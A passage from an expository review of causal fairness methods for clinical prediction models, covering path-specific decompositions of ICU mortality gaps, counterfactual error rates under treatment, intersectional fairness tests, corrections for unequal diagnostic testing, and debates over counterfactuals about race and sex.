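| Schizophrenia | Ordinary | 0.759 | 12.0 | −6.9 (spurious) |
| | Features weighed | 0.758 | −0.4* | −6.3 |
| | Most different features dropped | 0.698 | 0.7* | −4.2 |

*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

No correction was best for every disease, and simple feature selection sometimes did better than the causal methods. For heart attack and schizophrenia, a correction removed the direct effect with almost no loss of AUC, but reducing the other effect lowered AUC much more. Reducing one effect could also increase another. Penalising only the spurious effect for schizophrenia, for example, raised the direct effect from 12.0 to 19.4 points.

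Some of these results are doubtful. If a model omits sex, changing only the patient's sex cannot change the flag, so sex has no direct effect. Yet the study reports direct effects of −8.9 points for such a model in lupus and 5.8 points in heart attack. This is probably because the researchers estimated effects from only some of the clinical features, so effects through the remaining features appeared as direct ones. The same problem may explain some of the direct bias in the other models. Training for equalised odds gave an AUC below 0.5, worse than guessing, for three of the four diseases. This looks more like a failure of training than evidence against the criterion.

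AUC also measures agreement with recorded diagnoses. If doctors overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, a model that doesn't reproduce this error may have a lower AUC but predict more accurately who has the disease.

### Deaths in intensive care

Splitting a gap by path can also help explain differences in the data before anyone builds a model. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital deaths after admission to intensive care in Australia and the US. The Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients from 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, of whom 3.7% were Indigenous. The US data covered 38,844 Black and White patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of whom 11.9% were Black. About 7.5% of patients died in each dataset.

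The confounders were age, sex and, in Australia, the deprivation of the patient's area. The mediators were chronic health, reason for admission and severity of illness. The table shows mortality in the minority group minus mortality in the majority group, in percentage points.

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious effect | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect effect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct effect | −0.5 | −1.0 |
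| Total gap | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The total gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three effects has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in the United States, which lowered their mortality. They also had worse chronic health and more urgent admissions, which raised it. Among patients with the same age, diagnosis and other recorded characteristics, minority patients were more likely to survive.

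Plečko and colleagues doubt that this last effect is biological, because it appeared mainly in medical rather than surgical admissions and the two minority populations have very different ancestry. They suggest that poor access to primary care brings minority patients into intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier. Less severe cases would then make up a larger share of the minority patients in intensive care and lower that group's death rate.

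Other data fit this explanation. Indigenous Australians were nearly three times as likely as other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age group and admission type, the survival advantage tended to be larger where the excess in admissions was larger (correlation 0.45). Minority patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not know how common each disease was outside hospital.

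If they are right, the direct effect comes from selection into the data, like the link between deprivation and heart attacks in the first section's hospital example. The younger age of minority patients may have a similar origin, because people with untreated chronic illness need intensive care earlier in life. Both effects appear to favour minority patients but would then result from disadvantage. Plečko and colleagues warn that we cannot tell from the sign of an effect whether a group suffers discrimination.

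A model that used Indigenous status would predict a lower risk of death for an Indigenous patient than for a non-Indigenous patient with the same record. The prediction might be accurate for people already in intensive care. But if a hospital used the predictions to give beds to the sickest patients, Indigenous patients would get lower priority because their communities had too little primary care.

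### How the effects change over time

Comparing deaths in hospital gives one figure for the whole stay. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, instead uses the probability of surviving beyond a given day as the outcome, and splits the gap between groups by causal path for each day. Patients whose follow-up ends early still count up to that point, provided that, among patients with the same record, the end of follow-up is unrelated to risk.

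The study applied this to 249,958 Australian admissions from 2023 and 2024. Over the first three weeks, the survival gap in favour of non-Indigenous patients widened. It then shrank, and from day 80 was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The indirect effect kept growing, reducing Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points by about day 50 and by more at six months, but the direct and spurious effects offset it. A hospital that compared only six-month survival would have found almost no gap and could have missed the effect of worse chronic health.

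Analysing readmission requires a further assumption, because patients who die cannot be readmitted and probably had a higher risk of readmission. Plečko repeated the analysis with a weak, a medium and a strong link between the risks of death and readmission. Indigenous patients had more readmissions overall, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish the size of each effect. Plečko also notes that living in a remote area, which the data did not record separately, may affect both illness and survival.

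### Who may declare a path acceptable

These calculations can show how much each path contributes to a gap, but not which paths are acceptable. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as leaving that decision to institutions, which may have an interest in the answer. In US employment law, an employer can sometimes defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that the business needs it. A health system could similarly defend the algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, because the algorithm did identify expensive patients. Usefulness to the health system is therefore a weak reason to permit a path when patients are competing for care.

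*Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) offers better grounds for choosing which causal paths may influence a prediction. The paper is about measuring disparities, but its reasoning also applies to predictions. Jackson considers which differences between patients are "allowable", meaning that a fair comparison should adjust for them.

One ground for allowing a causal path to influence a prediction is that nobody can change the characteristic, as with age. Jackson notes the objection that doctors can often treat the effects of something they cannot change. For example, a clinic cannot undo a patient's history of diabetes, but it can manage the disease, and managing it worse in one group would be unfair.

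The choice can also rest on what society has agreed should determine who receives a good, which for medical treatment is clinical need. In Jackson's example, doctors decide whether to increase treatment for high blood pressure. Age, sex, blood pressure and diabetes are allowed to affect the decision, but education and insurance are not. If insurance were allowed, any racial difference in treatment that arose from it would count as fair.

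The answer can also depend on the purpose of the analysis. Doctors may consider a patient's social support before listing them for a transplant, because recovery is harder without help. But if a hospital wants to know why it lists fewer Black patients, it should not adjust for social support, because it may be part of the explanation.

The developer need not decide alone which paths to block. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) suggests that regulators, clinicians and patient groups could weigh the options if they knew how much accuracy the model would lose with each path blocked. Affected communities may also have a claim to authority over their data. Plečko and colleagues worked with Australia's Indigenous Data Network and followed principles that include collective benefit and authority to control. Involving communities also helps with interpretation, since someone who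 knows the local clinics may see why an apparently protective effect is a warning sign.

Those who decide also need to agree on the causal graph. Plečko and colleagues treated deprivation as a confounder of Indigenous status. Someone who believes that discrimination made Indigenous Australians poorer would call deprivation a mediator, which would move its contribution from the spurious effect to the indirect one. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) replaced an expert's graph of heart failure with one inferred by an algorithm, and every mediator but one became a confounder.

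### Deprivation and disease

Even when people agree on the causal graph, a path can be acceptable for one decision and not for another. Deprivation causes disease through smoking, poor housing and stress, among other things. Whether a prediction should reflect these effects depends on how it will be used in the patient's care.

Suppose a woman's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 6%, and 2 points of that come from the effects of deprivation on her smoking and blood pressure. Under the 2026 US guideline, her doctor should recommend a statin, because her risk is above 5%. If the developer blocked the path from deprivation through smoking and blood pressure, the model would predict 4%, and a statin would only be an option to discuss. The path should stay open for this decision, because blocking it would make her less likely to get a useful drug on the grounds that part of her risk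 had an unjust cause.

A care management programme needs to distinguish between two effects of deprivation. Deprivation makes people ill, which increases their need for a place, and it keeps them away from doctors, which makes them look healthier in the records. The programme should let the first path influence its predictions and block the second. The standard fairness model cannot separate them if both pass through the clinical record, because it adds them together in one indirect effect. *Fair Enough?* warns that more narrowly defined effects are less likely to be identifiable from data alone. The hospital may have to measure illness in some other way, for example by examining a random sample of patients.

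The case for blocking is stronger when a health system ranks people by how much they will gain. Deprived patients often have other illnesses that shorten their lives, so a scan or a transplant may give them fewer extra years. A ranking by years gained would give them lower priority because of their earlier disadvantage. A health system could extend counterfactual eligibility, which was proposed for race in lung screening, so that nobody is excluded because deprivation has shortened their life expectancy. But if places are scarce, some would go to people who gain less, and the total benefit would fall.

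A regulator that ranks clinics by how well they control blood pressure should adjust for the illnesses patients already had when they arrived. Without that adjustment, clinics in deprived areas will look worse, and Jackson warns that they may then avoid complex patients. A public health agency that wants to know how much deprivation damages health should not make the same adjustment, because it would remove part of that damage from the estimate.

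## When treatment or testing distorts the recorded outcome

Counterfactual fairness concerns what a model would predict if the patient belonged to another group. A different counterfactual question is what would happen to the same patient, in the same group, with different care. This second question matters because records show how patients fared under the care they received, while a doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know their risk without treatment.

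Suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack, and people in groups A and B would both have a 30% risk without it. Doctors already give the drug to 60% of group A and 20% of group B, choosing at random within each group.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a heart attack without the drug | 30 | 30 |
| Take the drug | 60 | 20 |
| Heart attacks prevented | 9 | 3 |
| Recorded heart attacks | 21 | 27 |

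A model trained on these records would predict an average risk of 21% in group A and 27% in group B. Both groups need the drug equally, and group A's figure is lower only because more of its members take it. If the hospital then treated only people with a risk above 25%, most of group A could lose a drug that works for them. This could happen even though doctors have recorded the outcome correctly and it is the right one to predict, unlike cost in the care management algorithm.

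### Error rates without treatment

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Y⁰ is the outcome a patient would have without treatment and Y¹ the outcome with it. Nobody can observe both for the same patient.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, replace the recorded outcome with Y⁰ in the usual measures of performance. With D = 1 for a flagged patient, as before:

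Counterfactual true positive rate = P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a)

Counterfactual false positive rate = P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a)

Counterfactual equalised odds holds when the false positive and false negative rates, based on the outcomes patients would have without treatment, are the same in every group. Calibration can be defined using the same outcomes, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% would have the outcome if nobody treated them.

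Error rates based on recorded outcomes can lead to the opposite conclusion from error rates based on outcomes without treatment. A perfect model would flag exactly the 30 people per 100 in each group who would have a heart attack without the drug. If the drug prevents 9 of those heart attacks in group A and 3 in group B, those patients are recorded as false positives. The recorded false positive rate is then 9 of 79, or 11%, in group A and 3 of 73, or 4%, in group B. An evaluator might call the model unfair to group A, although it correctly predicts who would have a heart attack without the drug.

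A model can also look fair when it is not. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, show this with a school that assigns tutors, and their reasoning carries over to the drug. Take a model that flags 80% of people with a recorded heart attack and 10% of people without one, in both groups. It satisfies equalised odds on the records. If it flags people whom the drug saved no more often than others without a heart attack, it finds:

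- in group A, 80% of 21 people plus 10% of 9, which is 17.7 of the 30 who need the drug, or 59%
- in group B, 80% of 27 people plus 10% of 3, which is 21.9 of the 30, or 73%

If doctors gave the drug only to flagged people, the share of people in need who get it would rise from 20% to 73% in group B but fall from 60% to 59% in group A. The fall in group A would be larger if the drug were more effective.

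### Estimating the missing outcomes

To estimate counterfactual error rates, an analyst has to infer how treated patients would have fared without treatment. This requires three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** a patient's recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the treatment they received, and one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome.
- **Positivity:** every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated.
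- **Exchangeability:** among patients with the same record, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare without it.

The simplest method gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. Suppose half of group A has severe disease, with a 50% risk of heart attack if untreated, and half has mild disease, with a 10% risk. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 40% of the mild ones. Per 100 people, there are then 5 heart attacks among the 10 untreated severe cases and 3 among the 30 untreated mild cases. The raw rate among untreated people is 8 of 40, or 20%, which is too low because doctors treated a larger share of the severe cases.

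The analyst weights each untreated person by 1 divided by their chance of going untreated. The 10 severe cases count as 10/0.2, or 50 people, with 25 heart attacks. The 30 mild cases count as 30/0.6, also 50 people, with 5 heart attacks. The weighted rate is 30 heart attacks per 100 people, or 30%, which is correct.

If doctors judged severity by how the patient looked and didn't record it, the analyst could not calculate these weights and would estimate 20%. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the records, which is why Coston and colleagues call exchangeability untestable.

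Both research teams prefer a "doubly robust" method, which combines such weights with a model of the outcome in untreated patients. It gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the model is correct, but it also needs exchangeability.

The same problem affects monitoring after a hospital adopts a model. If the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of 20% and treatment halves that risk, only 10% will have the outcome. As Neher and Wolfson point out, a model that is well calibrated for untreated patients will then seem to overestimate risk. If a developer then lowers the predictions to 10%, doctors might stop giving the treatment. If the hospital treats everyone above a risk threshold, positivity also fails, because no similar untreated patients remain for comparison.

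### Equalising the wrong error rates

Coston and colleagues tested a standard fairness correction on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew the outcome both with and without treatment. The two groups had the same untreated risk, and treatment was equally effective in both, but 71% of one group and 40% of the other received it. They started with a model of untreated risk that treated the groups alike, then adjusted its scores to equalise error rates on the recorded outcomes.

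| Average score | More-treated group, before → after | Less-treated group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People who would have the outcome untreated | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.36 |
| People who would not | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.33 → 0.34 |

The correction closed a 2-point gap in average scores among people with a recorded outcome. But it opened a 6-point gap among people who needed treatment, which disadvantaged the group that already received less treatment.

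The researchers also prove that equal error rates on recorded outcomes guarantee equal counterfactual error rates only under a balance condition that would rarely hold in practice. This condition can fail when one group is more likely to get treatment at the same level of risk, or when treatment works better in one group.

Their real data came from more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome was another referral within six months, and the "treatment" was an investigation. One model learned from all recorded outcomes. The other learned only from calls that staff had not investigated, and estimated what the risk would be if there were no investigation.

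The first model looked better when judged by recorded outcomes. But if the county had used it to choose half of the calls for investigation, the county would have missed nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from home. With the counterfactual model, it would have caught 73% of them. Removals are a useful check because neither model was trained to predict them, although they also depend on social workers' judgement.

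The recorded outcomes also made the counterfactual model look badly calibrated by race. The county investigated more of the cases involving Black families, and investigations reduced later referrals. After adjustment for investigations, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families. But the adjustment cannot correct for unequal reporting. If neighbours or teachers report Black families more readily, another referral is a biased measure of danger to the child.

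Mishler and colleagues developed a way to bring an existing model close to counterfactual equalised odds. Their method randomly changes some of the model's flags, with probabilities that depend only on the person's group and original flag. They use optimisation to find the probabilities that add the fewest errors while keeping the gaps between groups within a set limit.

The researchers tested the method on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, using data on 5,278 defendants in Florida and allowing gaps of up to 5 percentage points between Black and white defendants. The gap in counterfactual false positive rates fell from 24 points to 5, and the gap in missed cases fell from 18 points to 3. The overall error rate rose from 36% to 39%. The method relabelled a random 23% of low-risk white defendants as high-risk and a random 9% of high-risk Black defendants as low-risk. The data did not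 show who was released before trial, so the researchers guessed this from time spent in jail, and they draw no firm conclusions about COMPAS.

A hospital would find it hard to explain to a patient that it had withheld an alert at random. The method also has a problem when missed cases and false alarms are not equally bad. On the child welfare data, it flagged every call once a missed case counted as more than twice as bad as a false alarm. A statin threshold of 5% implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad. Mishler and colleagues say it would be better to build the constraint into training when no model exists yet.

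### Patients who belong to several groups

Comparing patients by one attribute at a time can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose a model misses 40% of cases among older Black patients and 10% in each of the younger Black, older white and younger white groups. If older Black patients are 4% of the population, the other groups are 32% each and the disease is equally common in all four, a comparison by race alone or by age alone shows a gap of only about 3 percentage points.

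Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, extend counterfactual error rates to such combinations. They calculate the gap between every pair of groups and report the average, maximum and variance of these gaps. In the example, three of the six pairs differ by 30 points and the other three do not, so the average gap is 15 points and the maximum is 30. The variance helps show whether a few large gaps account for the average.

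Small groups produce gaps by chance, so Wastvedt and colleagues add an unfairness value, or u-value. They repeatedly shuffle the group labels among patients and recalculate the gaps. The u-value is the share of shuffles in which the real gap exceeds the shuffled one by more than a limit the user sets. With an average gap of 15 points and a limit of 10, a u-value of 0.98 means that 98% of shuffles gave an average gap below 5 points. A low u-value is evidence that unfairness is within the limit. In an ordinary test, the starting assumption is instead that the model is fair, so a small study might miss a problem and seem reassuring.

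The researchers applied the method to a model that a health system in the US Midwest used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to specialised hospitals. They counted transfer as the treatment and examined 3,519 patients in six groups defined by age and race. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the u-values for the average and maximum gaps were high, indicating unfairness, but the u-value for the variance was low.

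Most of the difference was between patients under 55 and older patients. That alone is weak evidence of a fault in the model, because older patients are generally at higher risk from COVID-19. The study also counted readmission or death within 30 days, whereas the health system had built the model to predict intensive care, ventilation or death. Error rates also differed by race within each age group, but there were too few younger Black patients to calculate a confidence interval for their rate of missed cases.

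In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) present a Python toolkit that includes this method. They tested the toolkit on a model that predicts whether patients will have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis, using records of 3,880 people from the US research programme All of Us.

| Comparison | Largest gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|
| Race only | 8 points |
| Gender only | 17 points |
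| Race and gender combined | 33 points |

The model detected 78% of the surgeries among white women but only 45% among white men, yet all the u-values were close to zero, against a limit of 10 points. For this analysis the researchers used a version of the method that needs no treatment variable and takes group membership as the hypothetical change, so the results answer a different question from those of the treatment-based version. Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values can also be low when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, and that low values do not prove a model is fair.

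The glaucoma model predicts surgery, so it could also repeat any bias in doctors' past decisions, as could the earlier model for cardiac catheterisation. Neither analysis would reveal this problem.

### When doctors test one group less

Unequal testing can hide disease, just as treatment can hide risk. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) proposes a correction for diseases that get worse over time. The correction estimates the probability that doctors would diagnose a patient by a given date if they tested that patient as often as similar patients in a well-monitored reference group. This form of path-specific fairness blocks only the path through testing.

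The method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves through stages nobody observes directly. At each point in time, a person has no disease, early disease or late disease. They can move to a later stage but not back. The probability that doctors test them depends on their stage and on characteristics such as sex or diabetes. A positive test leads to a diagnosis.

In the study's simulated data, people with early disease had a 10% chance of being tested in each period if they were in the reference group and a 5% chance if they were in the underserved group. If their disease stayed at the early stage for ten periods, doctors would diagnose 65% of those in the reference group and 40% of those in the underserved group.

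The method also uses negative tests and the stage at diagnosis to distinguish a group that is tested less from one that has less disease. If doctors usually find the disease late in one group, they have probably missed it earlier. The model uses this history to infer each person's likely disease stages, then estimates their chance of being diagnosed if they had been tested at the reference group's rate. The researchers use these estimates to add the diagnoses that were probably missed in the underserved group, then train an ordinary prediction model on the corrected data.

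The researchers ran 200 simulations of 50,000 patients each. The table divides the number of cases that would be found in the underserved group if it were tested at the reference group's rate by the number each model predicted. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher ratio means the model underestimated risk.

| Simulated situation | Ordinary model | Group membership omitted | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
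| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in the underserved group | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Some cases are already undiagnosed at the start | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.01 |

Leaving out group membership barely helped when the assumptions held, because the missing diagnoses were still missing from the training data. The corrected model was closest to 1 in every situation, but faster progression made it overestimate risk. Late diagnosis can result from fast progression or infrequent testing, but the model assumes that progression is equally fast in everyone. Imperfect tests also badly distorted its estimates of how often doctors test, putting the reference group's testing rate for early disease at 44% instead of 10%.

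### Chronic kidney disease in UK Biobank

The researchers then applied the method to 123,460 UK Biobank participants, of whom 3,524 were diagnosed with chronic kidney disease within five years. Early kidney disease usually causes no symptoms, so doctors find it mainly through urine tests.

Diabetes had by far the strongest link with urine testing. The odds of a test in any six-month period were about 10 times as high for people with diabetes as for similar people without it, and 2.8 times as high for people with hypertension. Women had 31% lower odds than men, non-White participants had 49% higher odds than White participants, and people in the most deprived areas had 11% higher odds than others.

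The researchers chose White men from less deprived areas who had diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease as the reference group, because they expected doctors to diagnose these men soonest. The results do not support the choice of ethnicity and deprivation level. The researchers suggest that other illnesses, which the model left out, may explain the extra tests, and that a developer could limit the correction to the other characteristics. The published formula contradicts the written description by setting all three conditions to absent, which would lower the testing rate. The results fit the description better than the formula.

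The model estimated that doctors had diagnosed 58% of the people with kidney disease by the end of the five years, compared with 80% of those who also had diabetes. The correction reduced the ordinary model's ratio of actual to predicted cases from 1.55 to 1.01 among people without diabetes, and from 1.13 to 1.01 among people with diabetes.

Omitting sex, ethnicity and deprivation made the ordinary model worse for some of the groups the omission might be meant to protect. The ratio rose from 1.52 to 1.66 for women and from 1.30 to 1.61 for non-White participants.

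However, the "actual" cases in all these ratios include diagnoses added by the hidden Markov model. The ratio of 1.01 therefore shows that the final model fits the corrected data, not that the correction is right. People with diabetes are also an imperfect reference group. If doctors miss a fifth of kidney disease even in this group, matching its testing rate would still leave some disease unrecorded.

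### When to ask about treatment instead of race

A counterfactual about treatment or testing is easier to justify than one about race when a hospital could make the change, for example by withholding, offering or randomising a drug or a urine test. No hospital can change a patient's race and everything that followed from it. The analyst also has to model only one decision, and often knows what doctors considered when they made it. Wastvedt and colleagues prefer weighting to doubly robust methods partly because such a decision is usually easier to model than the biology that leads to an outcome.

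The treatment question also fits the purpose of most clinical models better. Coston and colleagues imagine a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If a model scored her as if she had always been a boy, the school might deny her a tutor. The school needs to know her risk without a tutor, which is high whatever the cause.

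A hospital has the most reason to use these methods when treatment is common and effective, and one group receives it more often or benefits more from it than another. If few patients receive the treatment, or it changes the outcome very little, recorded and counterfactual error rates will be almost the same, so the extra assumptions are not worth making.

Patients with the same untreated risk can benefit differently from treatment, though. If a drug lowers risk from 30% to 15% in one group but only from 30% to 27% in another, a model of untreated risk will rank the two groups equally. To decide who gets a scarce treatment, the hospital would also need to estimate the risk with treatment.

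A randomised trial can remove the need to assume exchangeability because it assigns treatment at random, but its results may not apply to patients unlike those who took part. Existing records cannot show whether doctors acted on something they didn't write down, or whether a group is diagnosed late because its disease progresses faster. For kidney disease, a hospital could offer urine tests to a random sample of undiagnosed patients in each group and compare the number of new cases with the number the hidden Markov model predicts.

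## How far counterfactuals about race and sex can be trusted

A hospital that suspects unequal testing can check by offering the same test to a random sample of patients in each group. No similar experiment would show what a patient's record would have contained had the patient been another race or sex. A claim about that hypothetical record can fail because nobody has specified what would change, because different answers fit the same data, or because there are too few patients for a reliable estimate. More data can make an estimate more precise, but they cannot settle what the claim means when nobody has specified the change.

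### What changes when race or sex changes?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that causal graphs misrepresent what sex is. An arrow from sex to another variable treats sex as a trait that exists independently of that variable. The graph also assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Analysts rely on modularity when they split an effect into direct and indirect parts, because they must imagine changing a patient's sex while holding the mediators fixed.

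Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main illustration is religion. They argue that practices and beliefs such as attending Sunday Mass, believing in the Resurrection and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what makes the religion Catholic. They call this relationship constitutive, as opposed to causal. If a graph instead treated these as separate effects of being Catholic, it would imply that all Catholics could replace Mass with Saturday services at a Jewish temple and Catholicism would still be the same religion, with the same influence on everything else.

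Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied for graduate study, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal graph treats choice of department as an effect of sex. They reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so an analyst who removes it is no longer studying the same thing. They would rather draw a diagram of the practices and beliefs that make up a social group, then debate which practices are unfair. Such a diagram might help a hospital examine its practices, but a developer could not use it to calculate a patient's counterfactual prediction.

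Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would make a counterfactual calculation meaningful. Some philosophers deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Others think that history and unequal power created racial groups, and that the concept of race is useful mainly for fighting injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that a developer who accepts this second view can change a person's race while holding the rest of society fixed. The calculation fits most easily with the theory that race is a biological attribute, which they consider outdated and harmful.

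They also ask which facts should stay the same. If a Black patient had been white, would she have had the same parents, neighbourhood and insurance? Counterfactual fairness holds fixed everything that race does not affect. But someone must still decide what race affects, and people with different experiences of society may decide differently.

### Asking a narrower question

Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, defend the comparison. They argue that a process discriminates against someone only if that person would have had a different chance of the same treatment as a member of another socially important group. The imagined society has the same social meanings and causal relationships as the real one, and differs only in the person's group and whatever follows from it. Nobody has to decide whether the result would still be the same person, because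 the comparison is with people who share the characteristics that group membership did not affect.

This reply works better for counterfactual fairness than for path-specific fairness. Counterfactual fairness changes a person's group together with all its effects, so there is no need to separate sex from the things that give it social meaning. A direct effect requires that separation. But Loi and colleagues still need to know which characteristics group membership affects, so they do not remove the difficulty that Kasirzadeh and Smart raise.

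Another reply is to change how other people perceive a patient's race, as Kusner and colleagues suggested when they introduced counterfactual fairness. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not agree about what they perceive as race. This objection is less serious for an experiment in which researchers give doctors the same case description, randomly label the patient Black or white, and compare the treatments the doctors choose. The label is the intervention, and researchers can measure its effect without a theory of race. But the experiment measures only how doctors respond to the label, not any effect that race had on the patient's health before the appointment.

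Whether a case counts as discrimination can also depend on whether we consider actual or perceived membership. Suppose a doctor undertreats a white patient whom they wrongly believe to be Black. Changing the doctor's perception would change the treatment, so the experiment would detect the problem. Loi and colleagues would not call this discrimination against the patient, because the patient is not Black.

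A hospital can often avoid the dispute by asking about a specific mechanism. The *KAISEN* study, which tested an audit method on simulated patients, cites research in which pulse oximeters missed dangerously low blood oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A blood sample shows what an accurate device should have read, so the hospital can correct the reading without imagining the patient as a member of another race.

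A counterfactual can also describe what would happen if clinicians behaved differently. The kidney disease correction in the previous section estimated how many cases doctors would have found if they had tested everyone at the same rate. It does not adjust for the effects of poverty or discrimination on the disease itself. This is usually an advantage when predicting present risk, because those effects are real and the patient needs treatment for them.

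### One set of records, two answers

Even a clear question may have no answer in the data. Suppose a hospital has records for 500 women and 500 men, and 100 of the women (20%) and 200 of the men (40%) have high blood pressure. A model predicts a 30% risk for anyone with high blood pressure and a 10% risk for everyone else. Would a woman with high blood pressure get the same prediction if she had been a man?

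Two causal models can have the same graph, an arrow from sex to blood pressure. In the "shared causes" model, anything that raises a woman's blood pressure, such as a salty diet, would also raise it if she were a man, and some other causes affect only men. In the "separate causes" model, every cause acts in only one sex. For example, a complication of pregnancy might raise a woman's blood pressure.

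| If the 500 women had been men | Shared causes | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 100 with high blood pressure, how many would still have it | 100 | 0 |
| Of the 400 without it, how many would have it | 100 | 200 |
| Total with high blood pressure | 200 | 200 |

Both models fit the records perfectly, and both predict that 40% of these women would have had high blood pressure as men, but they disagree about individuals. If a woman with high blood pressure had been a man, her predicted risk would stay at 30% under shared causes but fall to 10% under separate causes. More records of sex and blood pressure would not show which model is right. Records of past pregnancies might help, because they could show why a particular woman's blood pressure is high.

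A group's average counterfactual risk is easier to establish than each person's. In both models, the women's average predicted risk would have been 18% instead of 14% if they had been men. Counterfactual fairness is a claim about individuals, so it requires each person's counterfactual risk.

The average also depends on the graph. Suppose 1,000 men live in the area and only 200 of them have high blood pressure, the same rate as among women. All 200 have a hospital record, but only 300 of the other 800 do. The records would look the same, although sex has no effect on blood pressure. A survey of people outside the hospital could detect this error.

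### When the causal graph changes

The number of possible causal graphs grows very quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*). Algorithms can search for graphs that fit a dataset, but the data often don't show which way an arrow points. If A and C are related only through B, the chain could run from A to C or from C to A, or B could cause both.

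The heart failure study by Nagesh and colleagues compared an expert's graph with an algorithm's, and it shows how much this can matter in a small dataset of 299 patients. The table gives the estimated effects of gender on death in percentage points.

| | Expert's graph | Algorithm's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −6.9 | +3.2 |
| Indirect effect | −4.5 | +5.0 |

Both effects change sign, but this doesn't prove that the graphs imply opposite directions. With the expert's graph, the standard deviation of each estimate was more than 39 points, so either effect could easily have been positive, negative or close to zero. The effects are uncertain both because the correct graph is uncertain and because there were too few patients.

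The estimates from the algorithm's graph varied less, with standard deviations below 10 points, because the graph has only one mediator to estimate, ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat). The lower variation is therefore no reason to prefer this graph. The algorithm found only 7 of the expert's 27 links and added 4 others, while the best of the four algorithms tested found 10. The expert's graph is not a reliable standard either. It reflects the views of one specialist and some published research, and some of its arrows form loops, which the method of analysis does not allow.

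Valério and colleagues propose reporting results for many plausible graphs. The analyst states what is already known, such as which variables come first, and an algorithm searches for graphs in repeated random samples of the data. The analyst then calculates each person's counterfactual prediction under every graph and reports the range.

They tested this on 1,000 simulated people with a binary sensitive attribute and two other variables, which served as the prediction models' inputs. The table shows how often changing the attribute from 0 to 1 turned a logistic regression model's negative predictions positive.

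| What the researchers told the algorithm | Predictions that changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| The attribute comes before both inputs | 57.9% | 50% to 67% |
| The attribute does not directly affect one particular input | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

Without prior knowledge, the method could not determine whether the model was fair. Adding either of two assumptions gave a much more precise answer, but the two answers contradict each other. A narrow interval therefore shows that the plausible graphs agree under the chosen assumption, which still needs evidence.

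The method also assumes that the data include every common cause and that selection has not distorted the data. In the blood pressure example, the missing men would violate the second assumption, and the interval would not reflect this.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

An analyst may know that a result depends on a particular graph, but the warning can disappear by the time a manager reads the summary. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, want institutions to give a causal claim about fairness only as much weight as its evidence supports. They set four requirements:

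- Analysts disclose any assumption or omission that could change the conclusion.
- Others can challenge the claim with a different, defensible causal explanation.
- "Unresolved" counts as a legitimate finding.
- The institution matches its action to the evidence and to the possible harm.

They suggest recording this on a "Causal Card". The card states the claim, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the result holds under plausible alternatives. It then rates the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and records the institution's decision. The rating applies to a specific claim because one graph can support some conclusions well and others badly.

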